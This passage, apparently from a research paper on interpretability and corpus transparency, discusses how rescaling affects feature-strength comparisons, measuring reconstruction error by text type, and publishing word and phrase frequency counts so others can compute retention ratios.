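| Labels | Labelling corpus, selection of passages, number of draws, labelling model and stability |

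The entry on rescaling comes from Lamsiyah and colleagues, who note that rescaling changes the scale of feature strengths and so affects comparisons between studies. Measuring reconstruction error separately for each kind of text would be the quickest way to get warning of a blind spot. It needs only a small test set of lawfully obtained novels and no retraining.

Some model developers can't share their corpus or even a list of its sources. They could still publish how often each word and short phrase occurs in it, before and after any removal. These counts wouldn't let anyone read the books in the corpus, but other researchers could use them to calculate retention ratios for the words and phrases they care about.
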